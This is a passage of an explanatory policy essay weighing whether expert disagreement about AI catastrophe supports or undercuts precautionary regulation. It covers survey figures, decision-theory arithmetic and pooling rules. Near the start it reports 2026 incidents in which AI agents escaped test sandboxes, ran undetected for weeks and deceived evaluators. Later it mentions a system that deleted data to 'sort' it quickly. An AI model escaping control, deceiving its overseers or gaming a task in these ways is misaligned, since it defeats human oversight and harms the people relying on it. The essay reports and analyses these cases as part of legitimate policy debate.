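Many of the people who found the incidents alarming were already worried. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* says that events are now bearing out arguments that were once theoretical, but the organisation has ranked loss of control as the world's most pressing problem since 2016. Before the incident became public, METR (2026) had judged that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive for a minimal rogue deployment, in which they run for a time without permission. Recorded Future, Moody and Dooms explained or described the incidents in ways that do not require believing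 in AI catastrophe.

This roughly fits the adversarial collaboration, whose participants expected a METR finding of dangerous abilities to change the concerned group's estimates more than the sceptics'. The incidents may therefore have widened the gap between the two groups, even if everyone became a little more worried. They also fall short of the finding the participants considered, which required agents able to avoid deactivation in the wild.

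### Capability, deployment and propensity

The incidents are most relevant to the disagreement about capability. It is now hard to argue that AI agents cannot carry out a long, coordinated operation against real systems without a person directing each step. Experts can still disagree about how close such agents are to being able to escape control permanently. METR's reviewers thought that July's models could not yet do so, but evidence of faster progress suggests that models may soon be able to. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) updated strongly towards AI soon automating AI research in response to METR's assessment of Anthropic, but only moderately towards the runaway acceleration that some people expect to follow.

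These incidents also provide good evidence about deployment. Companies that knew they were testing dangerous abilities accidentally gave agents openings, and OpenAI did not notice for weeks. An expert whose low estimate of catastrophic risk depended on careful deployment has reason to raise that estimate. But companies and governments can correct this kind of mistake, and AISI no longer enables internet access by default in its cybersecurity tests. One summer of evidence cannot show whether they will stay careful under commercial pressure.

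Propensity remains the most disputed of the three. The incidents show that agents sometimes break rules and deceive evaluators while pursuing tasks people gave them, which is more than some sceptics expected. They do not show whether more capable agents would seek power or resist shutdown, or whether better training would fix the problem. Cotra writes that no settled methods exist for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control, and that companies' training may simply have taught models to do well on existing tests. The two groups in the adversarial collaboration disagreed sharply about whether AI would turn against people, and the incidents do little to resolve that disagreement.

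## The argument that disagreement supports precaution

Experts may go on disagreeing about AI catastrophe for years, and governments have to decide what to do in the meantime. Several lawyers, philosophers and AI researchers think the disagreement is itself a reason to take precautions now. Their arguments differ in detail but share roughly these steps:

1. If people lost control of advanced AI, the harm could be irreversible and as bad as human extinction.
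2. Qualified people disagree about how likely this is, and many of them put the chance well above zero.
3. Nobody can yet show which of them are right.
4. Until somebody can, a government should give some weight to the high estimates instead of acting as if the low ones were correct.
5. When a possible harm is this large, even a small chance of it justifies a measure that costs less than the harm it is likely to prevent.
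6. Some measures cost that little.
7. So governments should take those measures without waiting for the experts to agree.

Many sceptics could accept the first three steps. They are more likely to dispute how much weight the high estimates deserve and whether any measure is cheap and effective enough to be worth taking.

### Unsettled science as the reason for the principle

Druzin and colleagues sort activities into three groups by the state of scientific opinion about their risks. Scientists agree that activities in the first group are risky. They agree that those in the second might be, but not on how likely the harm is. In the third, they disagree about whether there is any threat at all. Druzin and colleagues place human extinction from AI in this third group. They argue that states developed the precautionary principle for unsettled questions like this one, so Principle 15 of the Rio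 Declaration rules out using the dispute as a reason to wait.

Some supporters of precaution compare AI with climate change in 1991, when scientists were less sure than they are now that humans were causing it. Vanuatu's ambassador, Robert van Lierop, told negotiators that small island states could not wait for conclusive proof because "the proof, we fear, will kill us". But the islanders had measurements of rising carbon dioxide and a physical explanation of how it warms the planet. Someone could think the islanders were right and still ask what the equivalent evidence is for AI.

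Druzin and colleagues answer that many leading experts are worried, and that this level of alarm meets the threshold. They also cite a 2011 opinion on seabed mining by the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, which required states to take care wherever there are "plausible indications of potential risks". Expert alarm is a rather indirect indication of risk. Officials can examine for themselves any evidence that worried the researchers, but if researchers became worried because respected colleagues were, a count of worried experts makes the case look stronger than it is.

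The lawyers also propose that no AI product should reach the market until its developer fully understands its possible harmful effects, including any threat to human existence. They concede that this reversal of the burden of proof does not yet have enough international support. Their proposal is a strong version of the precautionary principle, and it does not follow from the weak version adopted at Rio.

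### The survey figures

In their introduction, Druzin and colleagues write that over a third of AI researchers in a 2022 survey believed AI could cause a catastrophe as bad as all-out nuclear war. They add that "these respondents" put the odds of an existential catastrophe at 10% or higher. Neither survey they cite found this.

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) asked computational linguists whether an AI catastrophe on the scale of nuclear war was plausible, but not how likely it was. Thirty-six percent agreed that it was plausible. Some respondents said they would have agreed if the comparison had been less extreme, so the 36% may not include everyone who was seriously concerned about AI.

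The 10% seems to come from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), which Druzin and colleagues cite in a footnote to the same passage. That survey covered a different group, people who had recently published at two large machine learning conferences. Grace (2022) reported in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* that 48% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance that the long-run effect of advanced AI would be extremely bad.

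In fact, about a third of one group found a nuclear-scale catastrophe plausible, and nearly half of another gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. These figures are no less alarming than the original claim, so the mistake does little to weaken the case for precaution.

Druzin and colleagues say it is "generally agreed that the risk is non-zero", but 25% of the respondents to Grace's survey put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 0%. Some of them were probably rounding down, but a quarter of the sample is still a large exception to general agreement. Even if everyone accepted the premise, it would be of little use, because the chance that next year's wheat harvest will poison everybody is also non-zero. Druzin and colleagues would do better to rely on the survey's median of 5%.

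Another lawyer, Matthew Tokson (2024), slightly overstates the figures in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, where he writes that a majority of AI experts give at least a 10% probability to human extinction or its equivalent. If he means the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the claim holds for only one of its four questions about catastrophe, the one about losing control of AI.

### A lower bar for larger harms

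The philosopher Huw Price relies less on surveys. In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) proposes the title as a slogan for a rule of risk management: the more disastrous a possible failure, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He was responding to a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". He argues that the editors could not have been certain enough to dismiss the warnings, but does not take a side on how dangerous AI is.

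The burden of proof often depends on which mistake would be worse. Criminal courts demand more from the prosecution because convicting an innocent person is so serious. Emergency rooms treat many people as possible heart attack patients, even though most are not, because missing a real one could be fatal. By the same reasoning, Price holds that people who want to set aside a warning about extinction have much more to prove than people who want it taken seriously.

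Price's main example is the Space Shuttle *Challenger*. The day before its launch in January 1986, engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the seals in its booster rockets, warned that the cold could make the seals fail. NASA officials objected, Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers, and seven people died. NASA's management put the risk of a catastrophic failure at 1 in 100,000, while engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman put it at about 1 in 100. Someone who could not tell which group was right and gave the two figures equal weight would have estimated the risk at about 1 in 200, and an even lower figure from management would barely have changed that estimate.

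*Challenger* is memorable because the warning was correct, and it would help to know how many launches went well despite similar warnings. The engineers were also familiar with the part they predicted would fail, whereas nobody has yet built the AI systems in question, a difference Price acknowledges. Past false alarms would be less of a problem for the rule, because a safety team that never raised one would probably be missing real dangers, though how many are tolerable depends on how much harm each one causes.

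Price also asks whether sceptics have allowed for the possibility that they are wrong. A sceptic might put the risk at one in a million but accept a 1% chance that their reasoning is mistaken, in which case the risk would be 5%. Their overall estimate should then be about 1 in 2,000, or 500 times higher. Allowing for error changes a worried expert's estimate much less. An expert who says 50%, but allows a 10% chance that the sceptics are right and the risk is close to zero, only comes down to about 45%.

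Price suggests the safety record of commercial aviation, roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a "very crude upper bound" on the acceptable risk from AI. The median sceptic's final estimate in the adversarial collaboration was 0.12%, 12,000 times higher. But an accident rate per flight is hard to compare with a single risk to the whole species, and airlines reached their record by learning from decades of crashes. A low risk threshold is also easier to defend for investigating a danger than for banning the technology, because investigations are cheap.

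### Bengio's reply to the sceptics

In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024), Yoshua Bengio answers thirteen kinds of sceptic, from people who think human-level AI is impossible to people who think treaties will never work. His general reply, which resembles Price's, is that there is a reasonable case that the race to build such systems is dangerous, and the stakes are very high, so people should have very strong evidence before concluding that there is nothing to worry about.

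One objection is that this argument is a version of Pascal's wager. Pascal argued that people should live as if God exists because the possible reward is infinite, however small the chance. If extinction is infinitely bad, the same reasoning would justify any sacrifice to avoid the tiniest risk of it. Bengio answers that the median AI researcher's estimate is 5%, which is not tiny, and that losses do not have to be infinite to be unacceptable. Price also replies that the probability is not tiny.

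The reply depends on a survey figure that Bengio trusts only "to some extent", about as much as economists' long-term predictions, and he does not consider it enough to drive policy by itself. The figure does not need to be very accurate, though, because a true risk of 0.5% would still be far above the tiny probabilities in a Pascal's wager. This will not persuade a sceptic who thinks such numbers mean nothing. Bengio's separate argument for that reader is that superintelligent AI is plausible, and that it could plausibly have dangerous goals, if only because someone might give it such goals.

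Bengio also responds to people who want faster progress because of AI's benefits. He thinks it is better to cure cancer a little later than to risk everyone dying. This is the right comparison, but he gives no figures for either side of it, and some people would die waiting for the delayed cure.

### Disagreement as a sign of an immature field

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who believe that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, see the disagreement as a sign that the field is immature. In *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, a web supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that experts in a mature technical field do not normally disagree this much about how a machine works. Of the three researchers who shared a Turing Award for the work that led to modern AI, Hinton and Bengio warn about superintelligence, while Yann LeCun dismisses the danger.

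They point out that an immature field is usually a safe one, since physicists who were still arguing about the basic properties of matter could not have built a nuclear bomb. They think AI is an exception because companies grow their systems through training and can make them more powerful without understanding them. They ask readers to imagine physicists growing larger and larger bombs while still arguing about the principles behind them, in which case their disagreement would not be reassuring.

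Yudkowsky and Soares also contrast AI with the Manhattan Project, whose scientists, they think, would almost all have agreed that global nuclear war risked a global catastrophe. This comparison is misleading because that agreement is about what would happen if a war took place. Most AI experts would probably also agree that a hostile superintelligence outside anyone's control would be a catastrophe, but they disagree about how likely such a superintelligence is. The Manhattan Project's physicists might have disagreed just as much about the chance of a nuclear war.

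Yudkowsky and Soares concede that the disagreement does not establish their thesis. It is consistent with an immature field, but immaturity counts against confident warnings as well as confident reassurance, because researchers who cannot predict what their machines will do cannot be sure that the machines will kill everyone. The disagreement is better evidence that nobody knows how high the risk is than that the risk is high. An article in UnHerd goes little further than this, arguing that uncertainty is the appropriate response when eminent experts disagree, and that it is reasonable to find this uncertainty frightening.

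### The break-even probability

Bengio writes that decision theory leads to the precautionary principle. Some simple arithmetic shows when it does. Suppose a catastrophe has probability p and would cause a loss L. A government can take a measure that costs C and cuts the probability by a fraction r. Without the measure, the expected loss is pL. With it, the government pays C and still faces an expected loss of p(1 − r)L. The measure is worth taking if

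C + p(1 − r)L < pL, or more simply C < prL.

The break-even probability, above which the measure is worth its cost, is therefore

p = C / (rL).

If a measure costs 0.1% of L and removes a tenth of the risk, it breaks even when the probability of catastrophe is 0.001 / 0.1, or 1%. A measure that costs 1% of L and works equally well breaks even at 10%. So decision theory justifies some precautions but not others at the same level of risk.

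A small fraction of L can still be a large sum. If officials valued the loss at $1,000 trillion, which is several years of the world's economic output, the cheaper measure would cost $1 trillion. C also has to include the benefits that the measure prevents or delays, such as new medicines.

A measure's effectiveness matters as much as the probability of catastrophe. An expert who puts the risk at 50% but thinks a licensing scheme would remove only 1% of it should value the scheme no more than an expert who puts the risk at 5% and thinks it would remove 10%. Both think the scheme would reduce the expected loss by 0.5% of L. Very pessimistic people sometimes think that hardly anything would help, so people with a high p(doom) do not always support a particular law.

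*The basic argument for AI safety*, an online essay, leaves this out. It argues that even a 1% chance of developing, within a decade, a technology that humanity might not survive warrants urgent investigation and investment in precautions. A commenter objects that companies, governments and universities already take AI risk seriously. The objection does not make the risk smaller, but if the commenter is right, more work of the same kind may achieve less, which would lower r and raise the break-even probability.

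*Dark Speculation* (2025) raises a more basic difficulty, which is that nobody can list all the harms advanced AI might cause, let alone give each one a probability. It recommends that people systematically invent catastrophic scenarios and analysts then estimate the losses and probability of each. This would make the estimate of L less arbitrary. Regulation can also have unforeseen consequences, so the same exercise is necessary for C.

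### Five experts and five rules

The formula takes one probability, but a government that consults several experts gets several. Pooling combines them into one by a stated rule. For example, five experts might put the chance of catastrophe at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 50%.

The mean of their estimates is 13.2% and the median is 5%. Another common method is to take the geometric mean of the odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so the five experts' odds are 1/999, 1/99, 1/19, 1/9 and 1. Multiplying these together and taking the fifth root gives odds of about 0.036, or a probability of about 3.5%.

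A government could also act without pooling the experts' estimates. Under a worst-case rule it would act on the highest estimate, and under a unanimity rule it would take a measure only if every expert's estimate was above the break-even probability. The table shows which of the two measures a government would take under each rule, given that each measure would remove a tenth of the risk.

| Rule | Probability used | Measure costing 0.1% of L (breaks even at 1%) | Measure costing 1% of L (breaks even at 10%) | Most the government should pay for a measure this effective |
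|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 13.2% | Take it | Take it | 1.32% of L |
| Median | 5% | Take it | Reject it | 0.5% of L |
| Geometric mean of odds | 3.5% | Take it | Reject it | 0.35% of L |
| Worst case | 50% | Take it | Take it | 5% of L |
| Unanimity | 0.1% | Reject it | Reject it | 0.01% of L |

The cheap measure passes under all three pooling rules, so officials can adopt it without deciding which rule is best. The expensive measure passes only under the mean, and only because of the most worried expert's estimate. If that estimate fell below 33.9%, the mean would drop below 10% and the measure would fail.

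A minister who refuses to act until the experts agree is in practice using a unanimity rule, which few officials would openly adopt. Here the expert who says 0.1% blocks even the cheap measure, although three of the others think it clearly worthwhile and the fourth thinks it breaks even.

In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, Bengio suggests multiplying the probability of catastrophe by the loss and averaging the result over a range of estimates, for example from a poll of experts. If everyone agrees on the size of the loss, this is the same as using the mean probability. Averaging makes sense for a government that wants to minimise expected losses and thinks each expert is equally likely to be right. Bengio adds that such a poll calls for expertise in several fields besides AI.

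The geometric mean of odds has a different advantage. If new evidence doubles every expert's odds, it also doubles the pooled odds, so the result is the same whether the experts pool their estimates before or after considering the evidence. But this method is very sensitive to low estimates. If the most sceptical of the five said one in a million instead of 0.1%, the pooled probability would fall from 3.5% to about 0.9%, and the cheap measure would no longer be justified. A single answer of 0% would reduce the pooled probability to zero. A quarter of respondents to AI Impacts' 2022 survey gave that answer, so anyone applying this rule to the survey would first have to decide how to interpret those answers.

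### What the spread adds

If these five experts all said 13.2%, the mean would be the same, and a government that uses the mean should take the same measures. The disagreement therefore makes no difference to what it does. But if all five said 5%, the median of the original estimates, the mean would fall to 5% and the expensive measure would no longer be worth taking. In this sense the high estimates support precaution, and disagreement supports it only by comparison with agreement that the risk is low.

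Disagreement does matter in its own right when somebody might resolve it. Suppose a government thinks each of the five experts is equally likely to be right and is considering the expensive measure. If it acts immediately, it can expect to gain about 0.3% of L, net of the measure's cost. If it could first learn who was right, it would gain from the measure only if the answer was 50%. It would then gain 4% of L, and the chance of that is one in five, so the expected gain is 0.8% of L. Learning who is right is therefore worth almost 0.5% of L. If all five experts had said 13.2%, there would be no disagreement to resolve and so no such gain.

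Disagreement among experts is thus a direct argument for one kind of precaution, research into who is right. But the calculation assumes that research can produce an answer in time to use it. In the adversarial collaboration, the best question the participants could find was expected to close only about 5% of the gap between them by 2030.

Governments can also prepare to act on whatever they learn. In the podcast *Scaling Laws, Radical Optionality* (2026), Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI discuss a paper in which they argue that deep uncertainty is a reason for governments to build up their institutions aggressively now. Staff who can test a model or enforce an emergency order are useful if the pessimists are right, and if the pessimists are wrong, employing those staff will have cost far less than stopping AI development.

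### Planning for the worst case

Tokson recommends the maximin rule, which compares options only by their worst outcomes. Tokson argues that if regulation reduces a meaningful risk of catastrophe, it is better than waiting until somebody can quantify the costs and benefits.

But maximin does not support most AI regulation. A law that removes a tenth of the risk leaves human extinction possible, so the worst outcome with the law is extinction plus the cost of the law. That is very slightly worse than extinction alone, the worst outcome without the law. Strictly applied, maximin therefore favors doing nothing, as it did in Hansson's example of the dying lake. Tokson's conclusion fits the worst-case rule in the table better, because that rule uses the most pessimistic probability rather than the worst outcome, and so counts a measure as better if it makes the catastrophe less likely.

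The philosopher Stephen Gardiner considers maximin reasonable only when decision-makers have no reliable probabilities, some of the options have unacceptable outcomes, and people care relatively little about what they might gain beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees. The possible outcomes must also be realistic. Human extinction is clearly unacceptable, but many people, especially those who are ill, care a great deal about what they might gain from AI.

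Gardiner's requirement about probabilities exposes a tension in the case for precaution. Druzin and colleagues cite the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, a leading critic of the precautionary principle, who accepts an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" for potentially catastrophic risks "to which probabilities cannot be assigned". But Bengio and Price avoid the comparison with Pascal because experts do assign probabilities to AI catastrophe, and those probabilities are not tiny. Tokson argues both that the uncertainty calls for maximin and that experts can estimate the risk by multiplying the probabilities of its parts. An advocate cannot treat the survey figures as both rough probabilities and no guide at all in the same argument.

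### Cranks and plausibility tests

If a few worried experts are enough to justify precautions, one crank might be enough too. Suppose somebody claims there is a 50% chance that a new undersea cable will set off earthquakes that end civilisation, and nine geologists put the chance at 0%. The mean of the ten estimates is 5%, the same as the median AI researcher's estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome.

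Another problem, identified by the philosopher Neil Manson, is that a precautionary principle triggered by the mere possibility of catastrophe also forbids its own remedies. For example, a ban on advanced AI might leave humanity without the only tool that could have stopped an engineered plague, so the principle would both require and prohibit the ban.

Advocates therefore need a test that accepts Hinton's warning and excludes the one about the cable. Price would rely on the expertise of the people raising the concern. This works well enough for the cable but less well for AI, where it is unclear who the relevant experts are. Gardiner's demand for realistic outcomes is reasonable but leaves open who decides what is realistic.

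Daniel Steel, another philosopher, judges a warning by its content and asks for a scientifically plausible mechanism by which the activity could cause the harm. The story about the cable has no such mechanism. For AI, the Safety Report's three conditions for loss of control provide at least an outline of one, and all three conditions appeared on a small scale in the incidents of 2026.

Steel also requires consistency, meaning that the version of the principle that recommends a precaution must not also forbid it. This answers Manson, but it makes drastic measures harder to justify. An engineered plague also has a plausible mechanism, so a trigger lenient enough to support a ban on advanced AI might also count against the ban. It is much harder to think of a plausible way for mandatory safety tests to cause a catastrophe.

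Arvidsson (2023) drew on the controversy over the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva that some critics feared could destroy the Earth, to propose another kind of legal test. A judge applying it would examine how reliable a risk assessment is, including the people and organisations behind it, without estimating the probability of disaster or choosing between scientific theories. The test could be applied to an AI company's assessment of the risks of its own products. METR's reviewers raised doubts about the reliability of Anthropic's methods, and such doubts are a reason for outside checks whether or not the judge believes in AI catastrophe.

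International trade law roughly distinguishes credible minorities from cranks. In *EC-Hormones*, the 1998 dispute over growth hormones in meat, the WTO's Appellate Body stated that governments may act in good faith on "a divergent opinion coming from qualified and respected sources" (quoted by Druzin and colleagues). In a 2001 case about asbestos, it added that a government setting health policy does not automatically have to follow the majority of scientists. Both rulings allow a government to act on a minority view but do not require it to. Respected dissenters were not enough to win the hormones case, which Europe lost because it had not based its ban on an adequate risk assessment.

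## The argument that disagreement counts against precaution

People who oppose precautions against AI catastrophe often say that there is no consensus about the danger. They can mean at least four different things:

1. Nobody knows how probable a catastrophe is, so experts' estimates should not guide policy.
2. A government should not restrict people's freedom because of a danger that reasonable people do not believe in.
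3. Experts also disagree about how much harm precautions would do, so caution does not favour restricting AI over leaving it alone.
4. Governments waited for scientists to agree before acting on climate change, and they should do the same with AI.

Someone can accept one of these claims and reject the others. For example, a person who thinks the survey figures are worthless might still want companies to test their models.

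### Whether anyone knows the probability

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways: by induction from past cases, by deduction from a theory, or by asking the sceptic to trust the forecaster's judgment. They think all three fail for human extinction from AI.

Insurers predict a driver's risk by induction from the accidents of similar drivers, who form a reference class. Choosing a different class might change the estimate by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. To estimate the risk of extinction from AI, people have used reference classes such as the extinction of other animals, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these helps predict whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose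 control of it. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal points out that counting the deaths AI has already caused would probably give a very low risk, but that this estimate would apply to existing AI and not to the future systems that people worry about.

Astronomers can deduce the risk of a catastrophic asteroid impact. They have observed thousands of small impacts and can model how the frequency falls as the energy rises, so they can estimate how often an enormous asteroid will hit the Earth. They use data from nuclear tests to help work out how large an impact would darken the sky long enough to ruin agriculture. No comparable theory exists for AI. Some forecasters assume that human-level AI will need about as much computation as a human brain, but this assumption is doubtful, and it has no bearing on whether people could control such a system.

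The remaining basis for an estimate is judgment. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates of extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%, while three-quarters of the superforecasters said 1% or less. Narayanan and Kapoor examined the participants' reasons and found the kind of speculation anyone might offer. One idea was that AI might accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet to make computers run faster.

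Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's excellent record can hide huge errors about rare events. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. The second would overstate a one-in-a-million danger by a factor of 10,000. But this would barely affect the forecaster's Brier score, a standard measure of accuracy. The score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If the true chance of an event is 0.1%, answering 1% adds only (0.01 − 0.001)², or 0.000081, to the expected penalty. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that each forecaster would have to make about a trillion forecasts before the better one had a 95% chance of a better score.

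That number is so large partly because Narayanan and Kapoor assume that the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck affects their scores much more than the difference in skill does. If both answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel out and roughly 100,000 questions would be enough. About 1,000 would be enough if every question were about an event with a true probability below 1%. But even 1,000 is far more than anyone could collect for catastrophes, and skill at predicting other rare events might not carry over to AI. Their conclusion therefore still holds, although their figure exaggerates the difficulty.

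Tokson replies that experts have some basis for their estimates, because each part of the scenario has precedents. AI already beats people at chess and Go. One system that was supposed to sort data quickly deleted it all, because that was the quickest way. Humans have raised the extinction rate of other species to between 100 and 1,000 times its historical level. These precedents make each step more plausible, but they do not supply the probabilities that Tokson wants to multiply together. The data-sorting case, for example, gives no way to calculate how likely a superintelligent system is to turn against people.

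Still, the European Commission's test requires reasonable grounds for concern, not a numerical estimate, and precedents can help provide those grounds. Unreliable estimates also don't show that the risk is low.

Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the estimates are too high. They argue that people who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and that some scoring rules penalize forecasters far more for underestimating a rare event than for overestimating it. They leave aside reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, because they think the burden of proof falls on people who want restrictions. That may be a fair rule for a policy debate, but we can't tell whether the estimates are too high or too low by looking only at errors in one direction.

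They also write that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. One of their readers asks how they can know this if nobody can estimate such risks. This is a good question, because there is also no reference class for how a policy would affect the chance of extinction.

In *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus defends probabilities because they let people track who makes accurate predictions about AI. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this for milestones such as test results. They even agree with a Metaculus forecast that gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, but only because the question defined parity by performance in graduate exams, a measure they think means little. If they expected parity in a fuller sense, they would support making the safe arrival of such AI a global priority. So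 part of their opposition depends on how capable they expect AI to become, and new evidence could change that expectation.

Narayanan and Kapoor's later work also gives a reason to investigate the danger. *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) calls catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero but research might settle it. This is very close to what Principle 15 calls a lack of full scientific certainty. The paper's example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The astronomers took more measurements, which resolved the question. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise want governments to fund research on AI risks and monitor how AI fails.

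### Restrictions that reasonable people could reject

Narayanan and Kapoor's other main argument would apply even if the risk were high. They think officials who restrict people's freedom owe them a justification, and that a justification fails if it depends on a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. This matters most when a restriction is burdensome and falls much harder on some people than on others. For example, if a government banned open models, which anyone can download and modify, companies and researchers who rely on them would have to give them up because of a danger that many of those affected consider imaginary.

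Expert disagreement strengthens this argument because it is hard to call people unreasonable for rejecting a belief that many specialists also reject.

*AI as Normal Technology* turns the argument into advice for governments. Narayanan and Kapoor want them to choose policies that people with different values can accept, and that will do no harm if the assumptions behind them are wrong. They favour resilience, which means preparing society to limit the damage when something goes wrong. This includes hiring technical experts, protecting whistleblowers and building early warning systems. They oppose nonproliferation, which means limiting who can obtain powerful AI, for instance by requiring licences or banning open models.

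They also think governments cannot simply compromise between worried experts and sceptics, because the same policy can help in one future and do harm in another. Keeping advanced AI in a few companies might make a superintelligent system easier to contain. If no such system is coming, that concentration gives those companies too much power, and a flaw in one of their models could affect everyone who depends on it.

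Narayanan and Kapoor refined their position in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). They accept that precaution is sometimes warranted, but argue that a government needs a stronger justification if it acts on harms that nobody has yet demonstrated, restricts people who are not directly responsible for them, or bypasses the normal lawmaking process. They regard US chip export controls as modest and voluntary testing before release as milder than most proposals. They object much more strongly to licensing that would let a government decide which models people may release.

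Opponents of precautionary controls on AI fear that the controls would have to grow harsher over time. Nuclear weapons require enriched uranium, which is difficult to get, but the main techniques for building AI are well known, and the best open models are only months behind the most capable closed ones. Opponents also point out that the US government once restricted the export of encryption software because it might help criminals, and investigated a programmer who had released some. Courts and officials later undid the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking.

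Tokson objects that the rule about controversial beliefs would invalidate a huge number of existing laws. Democracies pass minimum wages, drug laws and gun controls even though reasonable people disagree about the beliefs behind them. The 2026 essay is less vulnerable to this objection, because it requires only that more severe restrictions have better justifications. But on that view legitimacy is a matter of degree, and a light requirement may need only a modest justification.

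A deeper difficulty for the legitimacy argument is that allowing AI development also exposes people to a contested risk. If a company builds a system that some experts think could kill everyone, the potential victims include people who never agreed to take that chance and can reasonably reject the company's belief that the system is safe. Liberal governments usually need a better reason to coerce people than to leave them alone, so restricting AI development and allowing it are not quite equivalent. But those governments also protect people from risks that others impose on them. They don't let someone store explosives in a block of flats merely because that person thinks it is safe, although the danger of explosives is undisputed and the danger of AI is not. The legitimacy argument therefore cannot settle who should have to live with the consequences of someone else's unproven belief, and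 whichever side loses has a fair complaint.

Resilience is also less suited to loss of control than to ordinary accidents, because it depends on society surviving the shock and recovering. The 2026 essay is mostly about people misusing AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons, where the case for resilience is strong. Schools and hospitals can repair their computers after an attack, and laboratories can screen orders for dangerous DNA whether or not AI helped design it.

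Narayanan and Kapoor admit that encouraging open models might make a superintelligent system harder to control, but they still recommend doing so cautiously and being ready to change course. Nobody can recall an open model once people have copied it, so this advice seems to conflict with their preference for policies that do no harm if the assumptions behind them are wrong.

The argument is also weaker where a danger is no longer controversial. Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, points out that it does not extend to laws about existing harms such as deepfakes. Since the summer of 2026, the same could be said of AI agents breaking out of cybersecurity tests. Even someone who doubts that AI will cause extinction can hardly object that a rule about secure testing is based on speculation.

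### Risks on both sides

Sunstein (2003) argues in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* that the strong version of the principle "leads in no direction at all". A regulator who keeps a new medicine off the market until its maker proves it safe protects patients from side effects, but leaves others to die of the disease it would have treated. Doing nothing is also risky, so a rule against creating risks forbids every option.

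Sunstein thinks people find the precautionary principle useful only because they overlook some of the risks. They care more about losses than about equal gains, and they tend to assume that nature is safer than technology. They also worry more about dangers that come easily to mind, even improbable ones. These biases could distort the debate about AI, because most people can picture a machine uprising but can't identify the patients who would die if precaution delayed a new drug by five years.

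The Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle* also makes this objection, which applies mainly to the strong version of the precautionary principle. Sunstein accepts that even a low risk of disaster can justify regulation, and cites government spending on preventing terrorism as an example. Governments can still take precautions, then, but they also have to consider what those precautions might do.

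Castro and McLaughlin apply a similar argument to AI in *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), published by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank. They propose an "innovation principle" instead, arguing that most new technologies are beneficial and pose modest, reversible risks. Under this principle, governments should encourage innovation and regulate only when markets, courts and existing laws are not enough.

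Castro and McLaughlin take their main evidence that precaution does harm from genetically modified crops. Some countries banned these crops even though scientists almost unanimously considered them safe. Castro and McLaughlin say such bans can raise food prices and lead farmers to clear more forest, and that African countries that delayed approval may have lost thousands of people to malnutrition. But those governments acted against a scientific consensus, so the example does not show what a government should do when there is no consensus.

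Castro and McLaughlin also concede that the precautionary principle makes sense for nuclear power, where a mistake can be catastrophic. The question is then whether advanced AI is more like a nuclear reactor or like the delivery robots they defend. They dismiss the idea of an AI takeover by quoting specialists such as Pedro Domingos, who said it had "no chance of coming to pass". In the surveys, many of Domingos's colleagues disagree. Most of the policies Castro and McLaughlin criticise, such as banning self-driving cars to protect jobs, concern harms that a government could correct later.

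In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, the AI researchers Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two colleagues make a more direct case against treating extinction as a priority. They argue that governments can pass only so many laws and that attention to extinction would draw attention away from problems such as surveillance and biased decisions. They also expect plenty of warning, because an AI system would need people until machines ran the mines, ships, power stations and chip factories, and people could intervene at each step towards that point.

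When both delaying and releasing a system carry risks, the usual way to decide is to ask which mistake people could correct. If companies delay a dangerous-looking system for a year and it turns out to be harmless, society gets the benefits a year late, but if they release it and it kills everyone, no one can correct the mistake. This is a good reason to prefer delay when the arguments are otherwise evenly balanced, but it does not always apply.

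The argument that disagreement favours precaution because an AI catastrophe would be irreversible fails if the precaution could also cause an irreversible catastrophe. A short delay is unlikely to do so, but a ban lasting several decades might, if it left humanity defenceless against an engineered plague. A government considering such a ban would have to compare the two dangers, and experts disagree about the probability of both.

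The argument also depends on whether waiting is dangerous. If Richards and colleagues are right that there will be warnings, governments can wait for one and then act. But OpenAI's agents ran undetected for weeks at a company that knew it was testing dangerous abilities. Warnings are useful only if somebody notices them and is willing to act, so even people who expect plenty of warning have a reason to want better monitoring.

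A precaution should also be easy to withdraw. A rule that expires after two years unless lawmakers renew it is less risky than a permanent one, which may become entrenched. The precaution should be proportionate too, since even a reversible measure can do more harm than good.

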